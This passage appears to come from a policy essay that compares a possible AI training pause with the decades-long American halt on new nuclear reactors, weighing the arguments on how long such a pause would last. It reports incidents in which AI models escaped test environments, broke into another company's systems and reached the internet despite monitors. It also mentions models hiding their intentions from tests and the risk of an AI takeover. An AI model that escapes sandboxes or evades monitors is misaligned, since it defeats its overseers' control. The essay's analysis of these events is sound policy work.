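| Who wants to build | Utilities with local monopolies, which could burn coal instead | Rich companies competing worldwide | Less long |
| Foreign rivals | The United States lost little when France built reactors | Each power fears the other's lead | Less long |
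| Cost over time | Rose | Falls for any given ability | Less long |
| Physical form | A large building on a known site | A data centre during training, then a file that anyone can copy | Less long, especially for finished models |
| Restarting | Slow and expensive | Possibly sudden | Longer |
| Worst accident | Thousands of deaths, perhaps tens of thousands | Possibly everyone | Longer |
| What people keep meanwhile | About 100 working reactors | Probably existing models | About as long |

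The last row weakens the common argument that a pause would collapse because so many people use AI. Hundreds of millions of people would object if a government switched off their chatbots, but most proposals would stop only the training of more capable models. Americans kept their working reactors after 1978 and did not notice the ones that utilities never built. Similarly, users would keep the AI they already had, and few would know what a better model might have done for them.

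The two technologies also become dangerous at different stages. An unfueled, half-built reactor cannot release radiation, so the government could let construction continue while it debated safety. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that an advanced AI model may pose risks during training, before anyone outside the company uses it. A rule to address that danger would have to cover research as well as products. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* thought drug development was a closer comparison than nuclear power because governments regulate drug research as well as the resulting drugs.

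### Proof of safety and the fear of restarting

Barnett expects a pause to extend itself mainly because nobody can yet prove an AI system safe. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, he doubts that companies could do so within decades, or perhaps even centuries, without a breakthrough in understanding what happens inside a model. Passing a test would prove little about a system that could hide its intentions.

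But regulators rarely ask for proof. The NRC licensed more than 40 reactors in the 1980s without proof that a reactor could not melt down. Utilities had to show that a plant could cope with a list of accidents, and the agency accepted that the list might be incomplete. Officials could likewise approve an AI model if its developer had tested for certain failures and could shut it down. Barnett's argument therefore applies to a pause whose terms require proof, or to one run by officials who are afraid to accept anything less.

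Some supporters of a pause want something close to proof of safety. One replied to Barnett that governments should keep restrictions on any system that isn't "pretty rigorously provably safe, forever". This person might see a restriction still in force after fifty years as working as intended.

Barnett also expects officials to be afraid of ending a pause because of the overhang of unused computing power. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, then after ten years a company could buy 16 times as much computing for the same money. A government that lifted the limit all at once would allow ten years of growth in a single step, and the step would get bigger the longer it waited.

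Fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities is a reason for a pause to last, but nuclear power provides no evidence for or against it. The first new reactors were late and expensive, and nobody had to worry about hundreds appearing at once.

The jump may also be smaller than Barnett fears. Companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips, though they would still need them to run existing models. Officials could raise the limit gradually. If they doubled it every three months, a sixteenfold rise would take a year. Barnett thinks a very slow restart would have much the same effect as an indefinite moratorium. That would be true of a restart lasting decades, but not of one lasting a year or two, provided officials agreed in advance what would make them stop partway.

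### Chips, rivals and falling costs

Governments could enforce a pause at first because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and only a few train the largest models. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed compare controlling chips with controlling uranium. Sastry and colleagues, who make the fullest case for this comparison, acknowledge that chips would be harder to detect because they aren't radioactive, and that releasing a finished model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Baker, who studied how inspectors checked arms control treaties, thinks governments could make verification manageable if they focused on hardware and developed the methods early.

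Companies also look for ways around the rules. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Nvidia has repeatedly circumvented American limits on chip exports. The NRC faced little evasion of this kind, because a utility could hardly build a reactor and sell its electricity without being noticed.

The cost of training a model with a given ability also keeps falling. Barnett imagines an international ban that makes computer hardware eleven times as expensive to produce. He says progress at the historical rate might offset this increase in about a decade. Better methods could offset it sooner. He cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months.

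How long a pause could last without drastic enforcement depends heavily on whether this progress would continue during the pause. Suppose a dangerous model costs $1 billion to train when the pause begins, and enforcement fails once it costs $1 million, a price that thousands of organisations could pay. The training cost would have to halve about ten times to fall that far.

| What happens during the pause | Years until the model costs $1 million |
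|---|---|
| Price of computing halves every 2.5 years, and methods halve the computing needed every 9 months | 6 |
| Methods improve at a quarter of that speed | 14 |
| Methods stop improving | 25 |
| Methods stop improving and hardware improves at half speed | 50 |

Jeffrey Heninger expects an outcome nearer the bottom of the table. He argues that a long pause would send money and talented people to other industries, so methods would improve much more slowly. Barnett notes that researchers can also improve methods by running small experiments and sharing ideas, which limits on large training runs would not stop. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has seen what happens to AI research during a long pause.

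Rivalry between states would add to the pressure. Barnett compares a pause to the attempt to abolish tax havens, which most governments want but have failed to achieve because any country that defects gets richer. The reward for breaking an AI pause might be far larger. Ord, another of the writers Hatz reviewed, found that Soviet spies penetrated even the wartime bomb project, and expects rivals to stay close behind any country that tries to develop AI in secret.

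Military rivalry may not end a civilian pause, however. The US Navy kept building reactors for its submarines throughout the decades when utilities built almost none. If the armed forces could keep developing AI under an exemption, they would have little reason to help companies get the pause lifted. Military rivalry is more likely to end an international agreement than to end a national rule that exempts the military.

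### Heninger's opposite lesson

In a piece for AI Impacts published a month after Barnett's, Heninger asks readers to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no reactor begun after that year would be finished in the United States until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, rules made reactors uneconomic and the rest of the country carried on. Heninger thinks this probably slowed economic growth, but other industries kept inventing things, and he would expect much the same if governments stopped AI.

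Heninger was replying to people who thought stopping AI would end in disaster. Scott Alexander had estimated a more than 50% chance of death or severe decline within a century if AI never arrived. Heninger thought the dangers Alexander listed were real but nowhere near that likely.

Barnett thinks a very long pause would need a global police state, which would have to watch small laboratories and suppress the exchange of ideas, and might have to go to war with countries that refused to join. He adds that the damage could outlast the pause, citing the differences in political culture that remain between eastern and western Germany.

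Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Heninger reports that Barnett accepts that ordinary institutions might hold AI back for about 50 years. Heninger says his examples cover global pauses of roughly that length and provide much less evidence about a pause of 1,000 years. He doubts that a police state would last 1,000 years either, because any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping.

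Heninger's history is better evidence that a national stop can last than that a global one can. France built most of its reactors while American orders were collapsing, and South Korea went on building for decades. He argues that inventing a technology is much harder than copying one, so stopping the leading country can slow everybody. His argument only partly fits nuclear power, since Westinghouse's AP1000 and several foreign designs came long after the American stop began. His list also includes biological weapons, which the Soviet Union kept developing after signing a treaty against them, and that case is closer to what governments fear about AI.

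If Barnett is right that a very long pause would require a police state, the pause would be more likely to collapse than to persist. As a reader commented under his essay, states would almost certainly prefer ending a pause to totalitarianism. Barnett replied that about a quarter of the world's people already live under closed autocracies. That makes a police state in one country easier to imagine, but an AI pause would need cooperation among rival countries.

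If Heninger is right, people could easily tolerate an AI pause of several decades. That should worry those who fear ossification more than it reassures them, since Americans could leave the nuclear rules in place partly because nothing went visibly wrong.

### Accidents and the rules that follow them

Some people draw a different lesson from Three Mile Island, that an accident is the surest route to harsh rules. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), an essay from the Washington think tank CNAS, urges light oversight now because a disaster would turn the public against AI. The full version in Just Security recommends government testing of the most advanced models, a central system for reporting incidents, and emergency plans agreed with companies. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* (2024) made a similar argument. It gave governments eighteen months to act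 and warned that delay could lead to "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that hampered progress without preventing harm. Congress had not passed the kind of law Anthropic called for when that period ended in spring 2026.

The polling supports the first step of this argument. Before the accident, about 60 per cent of Americans favoured building more reactors and about 30 per cent were opposed. Immediately afterwards the public was evenly split, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds were opposed. CNAS also cites an analysis that links the accident to a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. But American orders had collapsed five years earlier, so the analysis may attribute to the accident a decline that was already under way.

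The history gives much less support to the second step, that early moderate rules would have prevented the harsh ones. Three Mile Island happened even though the government had licensed every commercial reactor since the 1950s and had been adding requirements for about a decade. What was missing was a way to learn from small failures. The early rules also created the agency that later tightened them, so moderate AI rules might start a ratchet toward stricter ones.

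Moderate rules could still help if they made accidents less likely. If a serious AI accident had a 10 per cent chance of happening each year without rules and a 5 per cent chance with them, the chance of at least one accident over ten years would be about 65 per cent without rules and 40 per cent with them. The rules would prevent a backlash in some cases but not in many others, and nobody knows whether moderate rules would halve the annual risk.

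In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Professor David Victor separates two jobs that people call regulation, which are finding out about new risks and teaching companies to avoid them, and imposing binding rules and penalties. The reactor owners' institute did the first job through peer review that was initially informal and non-binding. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The institute has lasted almost fifty years, so a safety body can last without being harmful. But it improved existing plants and brought no new reactor orders. Victor thinks self-regulation works only if companies fear that the government will otherwise step in, and he doubts that the American government can still make AI companies believe that.

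The limits that insurance places on AI companies might loosen more easily than an agency's rules. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes that lawmakers assign liability clearly and make AI companies insure against disasters, as reactor owners must. Insurers would then have a financial reason to study the risks and encourage safer designs. Competition would also give them some reason to cut their prices as evidence of safety accumulated, whereas an agency gains little by relaxing a rule. But no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. Trout accepts that the government would have to cover some losses, and that insurance cannot fully replace regulation.

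It is also hard to predict which accidents will cause a backlash. An explosion at an army reactor in Idaho killed three men in 1961 but drew far less attention than the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which killed nobody at the time. Three Mile Island happened twelve days after the release of a Hollywood film about a near-meltdown, and officials contradicted one another for days. Political allies also mattered. Public support for reactors was similar in Germany and France, but the German movement against nuclear power eventually had a political party behind it and largely succeeded, while the French one had no such ally and failed. The forum post *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* uses Three Mile Island to answer people who note that Covid killed millions but led to little action against future pandemics.

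A movement to restrict AI might find allies among people who fear for their jobs. So far, public reaction to AI has produced few binding rules. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident led to inquiries, a bill that has not left committee, and voluntary pauses by companies.

### What counts as a mistake when everyone could die

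Kierans and colleagues compare a reactor meltdown with a takeover by an AI whose aims differ from people's. Both are rare disasters whose damages would exceed anyone's ability to pay, but they differ enormously in size. In the earlier example of 100 missing reactors, coal pollution killed about 500,000 people over 30 years, while meltdowns would have killed 24,000 by a pessimistic estimate. Rules that stopped those reactors would have been a mistake even if they had prevented every meltdown.

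The same calculation for AI could favor or oppose a prolonged pause, depending on the assumptions. Suppose a pause stays in place for ten years after most experts think it should end, and that the missing AI would have prevented a million deaths a year. The delay would then lead to 10 million additional deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, it would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.125 percentage points. If the missing AI would have prevented half of all deaths, or about 30 million a year, the delay would have to reduce that chance by almost 4 percentage points. Anyone who counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction.

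People who call a lingering AI rule "another nuclear power" therefore have to show that it led to many deaths, and also that either the remaining danger was tiny or AI would have brought far larger benefits than nuclear power offered. Those who believe AI could end humanity usually also think it could cure most diseases, so they have reason both to want a long pause and to expect it to delay great benefits.

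High stakes also make it harder for officials ever to end a pause. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction, multiplied by everyone alive, gives 800,000 expected deaths, which an official could cite as a reason to wait another year. The linear no-threshold model has the same effect on radiation limits, but scientists can at least estimate the risk of radiation at high doses and argue about how far to extrapolate. Nobody has comparable data for AI, so a critic would find it very hard to show that the remaining risk was too small to matter.

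### How AI restrictions have fared so far

Since 2023 governments and companies have limited AI in various ways, and most of the limits have ended early or weakened.

| Restriction | Who imposed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Block on ChatGPT, March 2023 | Italy's privacy regulator | Lifted after about four weeks, once OpenAI had made changes |
| Duty to report the largest training runs, October 2023 | President Biden | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
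| Promise to stop development if safeguards fell behind, 2023 | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk AI systems, due from August 2026 | European Union | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Training pause, August 2026 | OpenAI | Work resumed within weeks |
| Training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | Work resumed after 11 days |

OpenAI paused twice within about two months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach its "critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources into safety work, paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

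OpenAI paused frontier AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

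This pause resembles an aircraft grounding more than it resembles the nuclear stop. It may have ended too soon. OpenAI announced the restart three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

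Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. It had earlier made a much broader promise to stop if its safeguards did not keep up with its models. Under the policy it adopted in February, it would stop only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Competition therefore weakened the promise before the promise had led to a long pause.

None of this is strong evidence of how a government would behave. A company that pauses loses money every day and can restart whenever its managers choose. Officials lose little by keeping a restriction, may need a new law or rule to lift it, and would take the blame if something went wrong afterwards.

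Governments have not regulated AI for long, and their rules have mostly been mild. Italy lifted its block on ChatGPT once OpenAI had met enough of its conditions, but the issue was privacy and the fixes were easy. The European Union loosened its rules before companies had to obey them. Companies that had not yet paid to comply had good reason to lobby for delay, and those that have since paid may be less keen on another. California and New York have passed laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, though New York's does not take effect until January 2027. Neither state requires permission to train a model, so neither law can become a ban unless legislators change it.

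Stronger restrictions have so far only been proposed. In June 2026, Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous AI. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that this went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to protect its own position. In October, OpenAI's former safety lead called for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before companies release advanced models, according to Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026).

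Texas's August 2026 halt on data-center connections may be closer to the kind of restriction that lasts. It limits computing power whatever models the computers run, so evidence that AI is safe would not be a reason to end it. Several American states banned new reactors on grounds other than radiation safety, and some of those bans lasted for more than thirty years. But data-center owners have far more money and customers than anyone who wanted to build a reactor in those states, and the halt is too recent to judge.

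The leniency so far is weak evidence about what would follow a disaster. In 1965 the AEC was still promoting reactors, and a construction permit took about a year. Anyone judging from that record would have expected reactor licensing to stay easy.
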